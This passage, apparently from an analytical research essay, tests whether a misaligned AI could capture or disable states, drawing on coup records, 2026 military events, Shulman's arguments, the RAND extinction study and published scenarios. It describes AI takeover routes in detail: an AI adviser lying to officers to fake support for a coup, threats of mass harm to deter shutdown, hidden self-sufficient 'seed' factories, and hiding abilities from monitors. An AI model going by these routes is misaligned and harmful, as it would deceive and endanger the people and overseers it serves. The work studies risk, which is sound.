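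People still reviewed the targets, but they had little time. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many officers can work at once. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that reviewers had exceedingly little time and that mistakes were inevitable. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people could check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

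On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a human four-star officer will lead it and that it should reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027. A new command needs approval from Congress, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

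General-purpose robots were improving but not ready to replace infantry. Google DeepMind announced in November that a humanoid robot running its models had packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. In a simulated test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the best general-purpose language model controlled a humanoid successfully in 61 of 100 attempts. Urban combat is much less predictable than factory work. Cost may not be the main obstacle for long. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run in 2025 and could cost less than $1 with mass production.

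In civil government, many countries use software to decide routine tax and benefit cases, but humans hold the legal authority. Even when Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement in September 2025, it made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for the system.

### Does an AI inside these systems have a foothold?

In Luttwak's account, plotters start from inside a small but critical part of the state, and a general-purpose AI could already be inside one. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude during the Iran war, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision.

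An AI inside Maven could not take the next step that Luttwak's plotters take, which is to command troops. A colonel can order a battalion to occupy the television station, whereas Maven proposes targets and officers give the orders. A misaligned AI in that position would be more like a disloyal intelligence analyst. It could mislead commanders and do terrible damage, but no unit would follow it against the government.

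The short review times give the AI somewhat more influence than an analyst has. If officers approve nearly everything a system proposes, the system effectively decides which targets they strike. But they approve quickly because the proposals look like what they expect in a war their own government has ordered. An order to move against that government would be so unusual that even a hurried officer would probably ask where it came from.

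AI systems may have a stronger foothold inside the AI companies, where models already write much of the code. These companies are outside the state, so control of one would not be enough for a coup in Luttwak's sense. It could become enough if a model there helped build the systems that armies later bought. Davidson and colleagues describe this route for secret loyalties, and a misaligned model might use it for its own goals.

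An AI would have something like a colonel's foothold if a substantial number of armed machines could act without a human order, one model or a group of cooperating models controlled them, and the rest of the armed forces were unable or unwilling to intervene quickly. None of these conditions was clearly met in late 2026, but the first could be within a few years. The new American command might also lead the services to buy more of their drones from the same few suppliers, which would make the second more likely. Outsiders may find it hard to tell how close an army is to meeting these conditions, because there is no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

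## Capturing a state compared with disabling it

Coup plotters leave the power stations, the tax offices and most of the army alone because they mean to govern with them the next day. An AI might not want to govern. If it only wanted to stop people from switching it off, it could try to wreck the government's ability to act, or frighten the government into doing nothing. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists crippling humanity's infrastructure and centralising power as separate things a rogue AI could in theory do. Coups are evidence only about centralising power. If crippling infrastructure were enough, an AI would not have to win over an army, get officials to obey it or find a president to speak for it.

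### Capture, disabling and deterrence by threat

An attacker *captures* a state when the state apparatus starts carrying out the attacker's orders, and *disables* it when the apparatus can no longer act effectively against the attacker. *Deterrence by threat* leaves the apparatus able to act, but the state's rulers hold back because they fear what the attacker would do.

Capturing a state depends on the five conditions of a coup, or on substitutes for them. It leaves the attacker with a state that can still guard buildings, pay engineers and put out fires.

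Disabling a state does not require anyone to obey or accept the attacker. The attacker needs enough destructive power to stop the government from acting, and has to keep using it, because people repair damage and appoint new leaders. A government can lose the ability to act even if most of its staff and equipment survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a society in a crisis may still have expertise and equipment but be unable to get them where they are needed. A state in that condition can neither threaten the attacker nor be of use to it.

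Deterrence works only if the rulers know about the threat, believe it, and cannot remove it by striking first. They also need some reason to think that giving in will spare them, since a government that expects destruction either way has little to lose by fighting. If the threat works, the rulers stay in office with an intact army and a strong motive to find a way to escape the threat.

Conquerors have usually preferred capturing a state to disabling it. In the 2023 interview, Patel suggested that they rarely kill everyone in a region because its people are much of what makes it valuable, and that an AI might not have this reason for restraint. Shulman replied that an AI's restraint depends partly on whether the AIs are united. Rival AIs that fought destructive wars would weaken themselves and leave any AI that stayed out better off.

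### Venezuela, January 2026

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York to face criminal charges. Foreign soldiers carried out the operation, so it was not a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition. The United States removed Maduro by force without first getting control of any part of the state under him.

The apparatus survived almost untouched. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president, and her brother Jorge stayed on as head of the National Assembly. Fermín's *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026) reports that she made more than 50 appointments of ministers, deputy ministers and other officials in her first six months, and its title describes her rule as "tutelado", or supervised. According to Pulzo's *Delcy Rodríguez habló de la captura de Maduro* (2026), Rodríguez says she did not know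 about the operation beforehand. If that is true, she was not a proxy for the Americans when they attacked, but they made her something like one by leaving her in office.

Washington gained a good deal from this. In September, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright was in Caracas to sign oil agreements with Chevron and Eni, according to Guevara's *Delcy Rodríguez Comments on Potential Presidential Elections in Venezuela* (2026). In November, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he expected Venezuela's next supreme court to be in place by mid-December, with new election authorities to follow, according to The Rio Times' *Rubio Sees New Venezuela Court by December* (2026). It is unusual for a foreign minister to announce the timetable for another country's courts. Rodríguez promised elections, but by late October she had not set a date.

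The Americans got this influence by combining a threat with rewards. President Trump warned in January that Rodríguez could face worse consequences than Maduro if she did not do what he wanted, and she had just seen what happened to Maduro. One reward for her government came in October, when the United States lifted the sanctions it had imposed on her brother in 2018 for belonging to Maduro's inner circle, according to La Nación's *EE.UU. levanta las sanciones contra Jorge Rodríguez, presidente de la Asamblea Nacional* (2026).

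This deterrence went some way towards capture. The Americans influenced a working state without having to run it. When two earthquakes killed more than 2,500 people in June, the Venezuelan government had to respond, and MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) calls the disaster the biggest test of the government's competence. An attacker that had destroyed the ministries in January would have had no government to sign oil agreements or deal with an earthquake.

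### Iran, from February 2026

The American and Israeli war on Iran began with a much heavier attack, which killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders on the first day.

The Iranian state kept functioning. A temporary council took over Khamenei's duties, as the constitution provides, and within about ten days the clerics responsible for choosing a leader had appointed his son Mojtaba. Iran continued to fire missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, fell to a fraction of its normal level. Trump had urged Iranians to take over their government once the bombing ended, but the armed forces held together through the first month of the war.

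So the state apparatus survived in Iran too, though badly damaged, and men from the old system commanded it. The attackers destroyed many weapons and buildings, but in those first weeks, unlike in Caracas, they did not gain a government that would take direction from them.

One likely reason for the difference is that Rodríguez could expect to keep her office if she cooperated. Iran's new leaders had much less reason to expect that from governments that had just killed their predecessors and called for the regime to end. Iran was also far better armed than Venezuela, and its rulers had spent decades preparing for such a war. Two cases are too few to establish which of these factors mattered most.

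These cases do show that killing or removing a leader falls far short of disabling a state. Both countries had rules of succession and officials who followed them. To stop a government from interfering, an AI would have to do much more than attack its leaders, and would have to keep doing it as others replaced them.

Patel raised a related objection, that the Taliban and the Viet Cong outlasted an American army with far better weapons. Shulman answered that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position but could not suppress an insurgency within their ethical, legal and reputational limits. He said an AI that watched everyone through phones and cameras might not have that trouble. He may be right about an AI that already controls a territory, but someone has to keep the phone networks running, so the AI would be watching a society that still functions.

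The United States had an advantage over any AI of the near future because it could bomb Iran without cutting off its own electricity. The power stations, factories and repair crews it depended on were at home.

### The AI would need what it was destroying

AI depends on electricity, cooling, chips and repairs that people supply. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) puts the power demand of a large data centre at tens to hundreds of megawatts and argues that physical limits like these now constrain AI more than computation does. An attack on society that stopped people from running the grid would probably stop the AI as well.

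RAND, an American research institute, ran into this problem in a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They looked at nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate climate change. They concluded that nuclear war was not an extinction threat because people are too numerous and widely dispersed. They could not rule out the other two, although both would be immensely difficult to carry out.

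Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team concluded the AI could cause human extinction only if it met all four of the following conditions. It would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people to support it. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes a warning that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

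Vermeer writes that the RAND team considered only outcomes in which everyone dies, so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society was not enough. Even killing 99.99% of people would not count, because more than 800,000 would survive. Every government on Earth would have stopped working long before deaths reached that level. The finding that extinction is hard to cause is therefore little comfort to someone worried about AI disabling a state.

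The fourth requirement, though, is at least as much of an obstacle to disabling a state as to causing human extinction. An AI would lose its electricity when the grid's operators stopped coming to work, which could happen while most of them were still alive.

### How long the machines would last

Some kinds of dependence would hurt an AI much sooner than others. If 10% of its computers fail each year and it can replace 2% without human help, the number it has falls by 8% a year. It would have 66% of its original number after five years (0.92⁵) and 43% after ten (0.92¹⁰).

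The numbers are illustrative, but a 10% failure rate is plausible. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 200 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to faults in roughly 8% of the chips a year, although some of those chips may have been repairable.

An AI in this position has years to improve. If it can replace 2% of its computers in the first year, 4% in the second and so on, it will replace 10% in the fifth year, which is enough to offset its losses. By then it still has 81% of the computers it started with. It could attack before it had a complete chip industry of its own, provided it could build one in time. That condition is very demanding today, because making advanced chips takes thousands of specialised suppliers in many countries.

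If the grid fails, every computer that depends on it stops, even if nearly all the chips still work. This happens at once or when the backup generators run out of fuel, usually within hours or days. An AI could last only until the first of the things it needs runs out.

The AI could prepare for losing the grid by keeping some of its computers on solar panels and batteries, which need little attention. It would then survive with much less computing power. But computers cannot replace their own broken parts, so the AI would need robots to repair them and spare parts for the robots. It would also need to protect the computers from any people who found them.

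### Waiting until industry runs itself

Shulman has three replies to the objection that an AI depends on people. The simplest is that it could wait, as the AIs do in his scenario in which an automated army stops obeying. He adds that people would not have to build a robot army, because the AIs would be operating the industry anyway. By the time the AIs acted, they would have their own electricity and spare parts.

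This answers the objection completely if the wait succeeds, but Shulman names several problems with waiting. Someone might uncover the plot, or the AIs might disagree about when to act, because today's models could expect later ones to replace them. Meanwhile, training would keep pushing them to produce whatever people rated highly, including convincing plans for suppressing a robot rebellion, and would reward them for revealing evidence of a conspiracy. Shulman considers this wildly harder than the position of human coup plotters, who never had to send the reports that the authorities most wanted to see.

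People also don't have to automate everything. Shulman thinks the main benefit of today's concentrated chip industry is that it gives governments a chance to regulate before industry can run without people.

### Bargaining from a threat of mass harm

An AI that acted earlier could try deterrence. If it had a weapon able to kill most people, Shulman argues, governments would have to treat it like a nuclear power and might not dare to destroy its data centres. Patel objects that a government would realise the AI was aiming at a takeover and might prefer terrible losses to losing power for good. Shulman replies that the people deciding would see it as a choice between dying now for certain and accepting the AI's promises, hoping either that these were true or that humanity could catch up.

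Suppose a government puts the loss from the AI's weapon at 90 and the loss from a takeover at 100. It thinks destroying the data centres would end the danger, but that there is a 60% chance the AI would retaliate with the weapon first. The expected loss from a strike is then 54. The government will hold back if it thinks giving in has less than a 54% chance of leading to a takeover.

The AI's dependence on people weakens this threat. If carrying it out would also cut off the AI's electricity, the government might put the chance of retaliation at only 10%. The government's expected loss from a strike would then be 9, and it would attack if it thought the chance of a takeover was above 9%. Threats that would ruin whoever carried them out can still work, as nuclear deterrence between states suggests, but a government facing an AI that could not survive its own attack would have more reason to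 treat the threat as a bluff and strike.

Shulman himself says such a threat is not enough to take over everything. The threat could hold off countermeasures while the AI built what it needed, and it might make some governments surrender if the AI could spare those that did. The AI would then be using deterrence to get help from working states, much as the United States did in Venezuela. It would also have given up its secrecy, and every government it had threatened would be looking for a way to disarm it.

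An AI might also deter people from switching it off even if it threatened no one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, yet hesitate because essential services depend on it and nothing else can do the work. This dependence alone could protect an AI that ran hospitals' supplies and electricity networks from being shut down. The AI would lose that protection if it disabled those services, so it has another reason to keep society working. People can weaken the protection by keeping staff and backup systems that can take over.

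### Equipment that can rebuild industry

Shulman's remaining reply is that an AI might survive the collapse of society if it kept a "seed", a remote facility with enough equipment to make the tools that make other tools and eventually rebuild industry. He thinks an AI might not care whether most of its copies survived, because training and ordinary use constantly create and destroy copies. It might then accept destruction that would deter any human government, as long as some copies and a seed survived.

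Shulman's test is whether the seed could produce more parts than it lost to decay, so it would not have to match today's supply chains. The AI in the numerical example fails this test at the start, when it replaces 2% of its computers a year and loses 10%. If it replaced 12% a year instead, its stock would grow by 2% a year and double in about 35 years. That is slow, but the AI would not need to grow faster if nobody could interfere.

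Shulman concedes that this is an extreme technological demand. With present technology the equipment would have to be very large, so the AI would need to develop new manufacturing methods to make a small seed. Building the first one would probably take ordinary factories and workers, and testing it would take time. A seed could let an AI stop needing society, but the AI would still need a way to get through the years before it had one.

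Those years could end gradually. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machines that build an industry in space, argues that their dependence on human-controlled resources would be "neither binary nor permanent". At first they would need precision components and spare parts from Earth, but over time they would make more of these themselves. For most of this period, cooperation with the human economy would still help them grow. The same is probably true of machines that stayed on Earth, since an AI might be able to make its own robots long before it could make advanced chips.

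### Whether people would recover

An attack that disabled governments for a month would be a catastrophe, but people might restore them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats how severe a disruption is and whether it is permanent as separate questions. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not show that the disruption would be permanent, and neither does a failure to recover within some fixed period.

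For example, suppose an AI has a 50% chance of causing governments across the world to collapse, and that people would recover from this 80% of the time. The chance of permanent loss is then 10%. Anyone who considers only the chance of collapse would overestimate the risk of permanent loss by a factor of five.

The chance of recovery depends a great deal on what the AI can do after the attack. Survivors can rebuild without opposition if its computers have stopped, but if it still has electricity, working machines and a growing supply of parts, it can attack each new government as it forms. Self-sufficiency therefore lets the AI both survive the attack and keep people from undoing the damage.

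### When disabling is a real alternative

An AI could disable a society and survive if it controlled, or would soon control, enough electricity, repair and manufacturing to replace its own essential parts at least as fast as they failed. These resources would also have to survive the attack and the human response. As of late 2026, no AI had come close to meeting these conditions. An AI that met them would not need a coup, and we could learn almost nothing about its chances from past coups.

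An AI that didn't meet them might still try to disable only the parts of a state that might interfere, such as its military command, and leave the utilities alone. Engineers might well keep working for a while out of habit and for their pay. But new leaders can appear within days, as they did in Iran. The AI would have to stop each of them from organising resistance while keeping the engineers at work, which is closer to occupying a country than to disabling it.

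An AI could also disable one country while depending on another. It might run on servers in a country that had made a deal with it, and attack that country's enemy. This could become possible well before AI was self-sufficient. The AI would still need its host's cooperation, as well as chips and spare parts from many other countries, some of which might turn against both the AI and its host.

In each of these cases the AI depends on people who run power stations, make parts and repair machines. Those people need food, wages, transport and protection, and someone has to organise all of this. That is much of what a state apparatus does, and coup leaders inherit that apparatus. An AI could get the same support from a government that was captured, allied or too frightened to refuse, and a large company might supply part of it. But all of these organisations need their people to keep taking orders,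 so the AI would still face the problems of obedience and acceptance.

An AI that could capture a state might therefore have good reason to do so first and dispense with people later. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI rulers build a self-contained robot economy before they turn on the people who had kept the old one running. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to the RAND study, argues that an AI in secure control could take as long as it liked over whatever it planned next. If so, the AI's need for human workers would not protect people after a successful capture, and would only give them time to resist while that need lasted.

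## How much the record of coups should change an estimate

An AI that still depended on people would have to capture a working state or get help from one. People have captured states hundreds of times since the Second World War. That record is useful for estimating the probability that an AI could do it too, but it consists of cases in which human insiders chose when to strike, mostly in poor countries.

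### What the datasets count

Powell and Thyne's data contain 491 coup attempts since 1950, about half of them successful, according to *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*. The data cover more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there were about four attempts per country per century, two of them successful. In the same data, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* counts 245 leaders removed by coups between 1950 and 2024.

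The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a registry at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never became attempts. It has almost twice as many successful coups as Powell and Thyne's data, partly because it counts more kinds of event. The totals also depend on how thoroughly researchers search. In 2026 the Cline Center added 67 events, 47 of which it found by checking another dataset. Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions to their list. The success rate varies less than the totals. It is about 50% in Powell and Thyne's data and in Singh's, and 54% in the Cline Center's if we exclude conspiracies.

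Coup attempts became less frequent after the Cold War, but a larger share of them succeeded, as Quartz's *Coups d'etat have become less common but more successful* reported in 2016. A run of successful coups in Africa since 2020 has interrupted the decline.

Countries vary widely around the average of four attempts per century. If a third of countries had 12 attempts per century and the rest had none, the average would still be four. Davidson and colleagues point out that mature democracies rarely have even a coup attempt, so an estimate for the United States should start far below the world average.

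### Which plots get into the record

About half of coup attempts succeed, but a group that wants power may have a much lower chance of getting it. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that plotters do not act without some assurance of success, because failure is so dangerous. Suppose that 100 groups of officers want to seize power, of which 20 have a 60% chance of succeeding and 80 have a 10% chance. If only the 20 strong groups act, 12 of them succeed, and the recorded success rate is 60%. If all 100 had acted, the rate would have been 20%.

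Early failures also tend to disappear from the data. Powell and Thyne count only overt attempts, so their list leaves out plots that end in a quiet arrest or are abandoned. Counting the Cline Center's 281 recorded conspiracies as failures lowers the success rate in its data from 54% to 41%. If there were also three unrecorded conspiracies for every recorded one, the rate would be 24%. Nobody knows how many go unrecorded, because the best-hidden plots leave no trace when the plotters give up.

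An AI that could wait would also choose when to act, so it might have a high chance of success once it did. We would learn little about whether it was safe from its not having acted yet. We would most like to know how often it would get a good opportunity, which the success rate of past coups does not measure.

People who attempted coups also had advantages that an AI might lack. In *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre 2026), a dataset covering 1950 to 2020, soldiers led most coups and civilians led only a small number, with high-ranking officers the largest group. The success rate of about half therefore mainly describes people who already had troops or rank.

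### A century of change in a few years

Finnveden thinks recent history contains more than one civil war and one coup per country per century. Technological change, economic change and political bargaining drive these events, and all three depend heavily on thinking, which AI could do much faster than people. He expects more than a century's worth of economic and technological change during the period in which AI overtakes humans. If conflict sped up in proportion, a civil war during that period would be unsurprising.

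The average rate of coups supports his starting point. If attempts happen independently and we expect n of them, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ⁿ. A country with the average rate would have a 98% chance of at least one attempt during a century's worth of change (n = 4). A country that normally had one attempt in a thousand years would have a 10% chance (n = 0.1). The United States has had one civil war in about 250 years, which would give it a 33% chance of another (n = 0.4), though a rate based on a single war is very uncertain.

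These figures are based on the assumption that the rate of conflict depends on the pace of technological and economic change, not on how many years pass. There is little support for this in history since 1950. The world economy grew enormously after the Cold War, yet coup attempts became less frequent. West Germany recovered from the war and became rich without a coup, while South Korea had coups in 1961 and 1979 as it developed. Coups are also much more common in poor countries, so an AI boom that made most people richer might reduce the risk.

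The boom might also be very disruptive. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to cause job losses, sharper rivalry between states and bitter new disputes, such as over whether AI systems should have rights. They cite research that links this kind of upheaval to coups. But some causes of coups would probably not speed up much. An officer's resentment at a missed promotion grows over years, and plotters would still need time to find out whom they can trust.

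Finnveden's argument can hold even if most coup attempts depend on calendar time rather than the amount of change. Suppose that a share s of attempts scales with the amount of change and the rest with calendar time. In five years containing a century's worth of change, a country with the average rate could then expect 4s + 0.2(1 − s) attempts. That is 4 if s is 1, and 2.1 if s is a half. Even if s is only a tenth, it is 0.58, nearly three times the usual 0.2.

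It is also uncertain whether so much change will fit into so few years. The best available measurement covers only one company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. A century of change in five years would be a twentyfold speed-up across the whole economy. Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

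More coups and wars would not by themselves mean that humans lost to AI. Finnveden expects humans to lose because they might by then own most of the wealth while contributing nothing to the economy and having no military power. They would also be easy to tell apart from AIs, and so an obvious group for AIs to combine against. The AIs would not all have to cooperate, since Cortés and Pizarro won while fighting other Spaniards.

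This may be a fair description of a world in which machines do all the work and fighting. But it depends on that assumption, and the frequency of past coups is no evidence that the assumption is true. Most coups have replaced one group of human rulers with another. An AI civil war could also have humans and AIs on both sides.

### Turning the record into a probability

Bayes' theorem shows how far a piece of evidence should move an estimate. We write the estimate as odds and multiply them by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. An estimate of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false changes the odds to 1.5 to 9, which is 14%. Evidence that is five times as likely changes them to 5 to 9, which is 36%.

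The larger change fits the claim that one state can fall fast. If small groups could not bring down governments within hours, there would be almost no cases like Dahomey in 1967. For states in general, the claim's probability should be much higher than 36%, because hundreds of successful coups nearly prove it. A multiplier of five is more reasonable for a particular state that has never had a coup, since its army and institutions may differ from those of the states that fell.

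The smaller change applies to the claim that an AI could disempower humanity. The history of coups would look almost the same whether or not this claim was true. Officers could depose presidents even if no AI could ever get soldiers to obey it, keep its own power stations running or overcome the other countries. The multiplier is still a little above 1 because coups show that a state can fall to a force that could not defeat its whole army, which removes one reason to doubt the claim.

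Nobody has measured these multipliers, and reasonable people could choose others. But multiplying the odds by 1.5 again for every coup would be a mistake. Ten coups would then raise an estimate from 10% to 87%, although the tenth adds almost no information about AI beyond the first nine. Someone who already considered the history of coups in reaching 10% should not raise that estimate at all.

The result also depends heavily on where a person starts:

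| Estimate before considering coups | Evidence 1.5 times likelier if true | Evidence 5 times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 14% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 90% | 93% | 98% |

People who study the question start very far apart. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an introduction to the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. *The Problem* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years reasonable and on another occasion put the existential threat above 50%. These are estimates of what will happen, sometimes of extinction in particular, so they can't be compared directly with an estimate of what an AI could do. Still, with a multiplier of 1.5, someone who starts at 1%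 and someone who starts at 90% will disagree about as much after studying coups as before.

### From one state to all of them

When a coup succeeds in one state, other governments usually stand by, since the new rulers rarely threaten them. An AI trying to disempower humanity would have to deal with those governments too. Suppose it had to seize ten states and had a 50% chance in each. If the outcomes were independent, its chance of seizing all ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

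The outcomes might instead be correlated, because the states could depend on the same technology. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one AI project designs most military systems in a hurry, it may reuse so much software that a few flaws compromise most of them. Their warning concerns one country's forces, but countries that bought from the same suppliers could share those flaws. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a shared flaw lets the AI take all ten states, and that without the flaw it has a one-in-six chance in each. Its chance in any one state is still 50%, but its chance of taking all ten is now about 40%.

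Seizing one state could also make the others harder to seize. If the AI moved against them one at a time, the remaining governments could disconnect suspect systems or attack the computers it was running on. If its chance of seizing each of the other nine fell to 25%, it would take all ten about once in 500,000 tries. Shared systems would therefore help an AI most if it struck everywhere at once, before anyone had reacted.

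Davidson and colleagues describe how coup leaders could gain world power through the state that leads in AI, which is currently the United States and could in future be China. A misaligned AI that took this route would not need ten separate seizures. If it had a 10% chance of taking the leading state and, having done so, a 30% chance of dominating the others, its overall chance would be 3%, far higher than one in a thousand.

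The history of coups is evidence only about the 10%, and fairly weak evidence, because the leading state is now a rich democracy that has never had a successful coup. If studying coups doubled that figure to 20%, the overall chance would rise from 3% to 6%. The 30% depends on how far ahead the leading state is and how its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons, respond.

Finnveden gives a reason to think that a small lead in AI could become decisive. If two developers' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, a developer with a four-month lead stays ahead by a constant ratio. But if AI speeds up its own development enough, growth may become hyperbolic, which means that the formula for capability reaches infinity at a finite date. In a simple version, a developer's capability is 1 divided by the number of months it has left before that date. A leader with 12 months left is about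 1.3 times as capable as a rival with 16. Eleven months later, they have 1 and 5 months left, and the leader is 5 times as capable.

Real growth would hit limits before it became infinite, and rivals could narrow the gap by copying or stealing the leader's advances. Finnveden acknowledges that the advantage grows in this way only if other developers do not benefit from those advances. He writes about companies, but the same reasoning would apply to countries.

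### Evidence from the AI systems themselves

Studies of current AI models bear more directly than the record of coups on whether an AI would try to take power and could get away with it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, the company rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

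In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, as the company had claimed. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

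The review was fairly brief, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it did neither.

They agreed because the models were weak, so their judgement stays useful only until someone builds a stronger model, whereas good safeguards might protect people from that model too. If models now improve twice as fast as before, six months bring as much progress as a year used to. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

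The direct evidence is still poor. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI systems might try to weaken or end human control. Companies report how their models score on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. A good score might then be almost as likely from a misaligned model as from a safe one, and its multiplier would be close to 1, as it is for the history of coups.

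Better tests could produce stronger evidence. For example, investigators might catch a model deliberately hiding an ability to evade its monitors. That discovery would be much more likely if AI could take over than if it could not, so a multiplier of five might be too low. The coup attempt in Niger in August 2026 should hardly change the estimate, because countries with unpaid soldiers and unpopular rulers have coup attempts regardless of what AI can do.

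## Three published scenarios put to the test

A takeover scenario describes who acts, in what order and with whose help, so we can check it against the five conditions of a coup: a foothold inside the state, an expectation of victory, continued obedience, acceptance, and a working state to inherit. Three published scenarios use coups differently. In one, army officers carry out a coup with the help of AI. In another, an AI considers a coup and decides against it. The third compares an AI takeover to a revolution.

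### Officers who hack an AI adviser

In one short story from *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, the armed forces have not fully automated but rely heavily on AI for strategic advice. Several companies sell AI advisers, but most personnel use the same one because it is the most capable. As tension with a foreign power grows, some high-ranking officials become convinced that the civilian government will do irreparable harm to national security. Among them are the few officers with clearance to use the most advanced hacking tools. They hack the adviser and make it tell everyone in the military, at the same moment, that a coup has broad support and is already virtually complete. They then occupy the main government buildings and set up an interim government, and nobody in the military seriously resists.

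This is a true coup, and its leaders meet most of the conditions the way coup leaders usually do. Their ranks and clearances give them a foothold. The adviser creates the expectation of victory, as a captured radio station would. Staff keep obeying because they know the generals giving the orders, and the ministries and power stations are untouched. The story ends before the public or foreign governments react, so we don't learn whether they accept the new rulers.

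Private messages leave each officer wondering what the others have heard. A shared adviser also avoids this problem, because officers who know that nearly all their colleagues use it can guess that those colleagues have received the same news. If they ask one another, the answers will seem to confirm it.

The story depends most on officers trusting the adviser for a few hours. Suppose an officer at first gives the coup a 10% chance of success. He thinks the adviser would report broad support 90% of the time if the coup were going to succeed, and 5% of the time if it were going to fail. The report should raise his estimate to 67%, enough to win over a soldier who needs a 60% chance to desert the government. But if he suspects hacking and thinks the adviser would report broad support 25% of the time even if the coup were going to fail, his estimate rises only to 29%.

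Buying AI from several providers, a safeguard Davidson and colleagues recommend, may not be enough here, because the armed forces in their story had several providers and most people chose the same one. Officers would be safer if they routinely checked one AI adviser against another, since the plotters would then have to hack both.

### If the adviser acted for itself

If the adviser sent the same message for its own purposes, with no hackers involved, it would be better placed than they were because it wouldn't need to break in. But officers would want to know whose coup had succeeded. Many would be put off if the adviser named itself, and a general named without his knowledge could deny the story unless he welcomed the role. An adviser that had talked to thousands of officers for months might know which generals would welcome it, and could tell each of them that the others had already agreed.

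Someone would also have to occupy buildings. In the original story the plotters arrange this, but the adviser would need a unit commander to believe that a superior had ordered him to move.

Even if all this worked, human generals would run the interim government and inherit the state. Officials would obey them, and foreign governments would deal with them. The adviser would be like a foreign sponsor whose proxies have just taken office. It would also be easier to discover than most sponsors, because officers who compared notes would find that it had lied to all of them. The new rulers might be grateful for the lie, but they would have good reason to replace the adviser.

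So an AI might start a coup this way, perhaps a very fast one, and still leave humans in charge. To turn the coup into an AI takeover, it would have to keep the generals dependent on it until it no longer needed them. The scenario would then depend on how the generals behaved over months or years, which is much harder to predict than how officers react to one message.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

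Millions of people have read *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario from the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters include Kokotajlo, who earlier wrote about Cortés and Pizarro. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and has two endings. The forecasters first wrote the "race" ending, which seemed most plausible to them.

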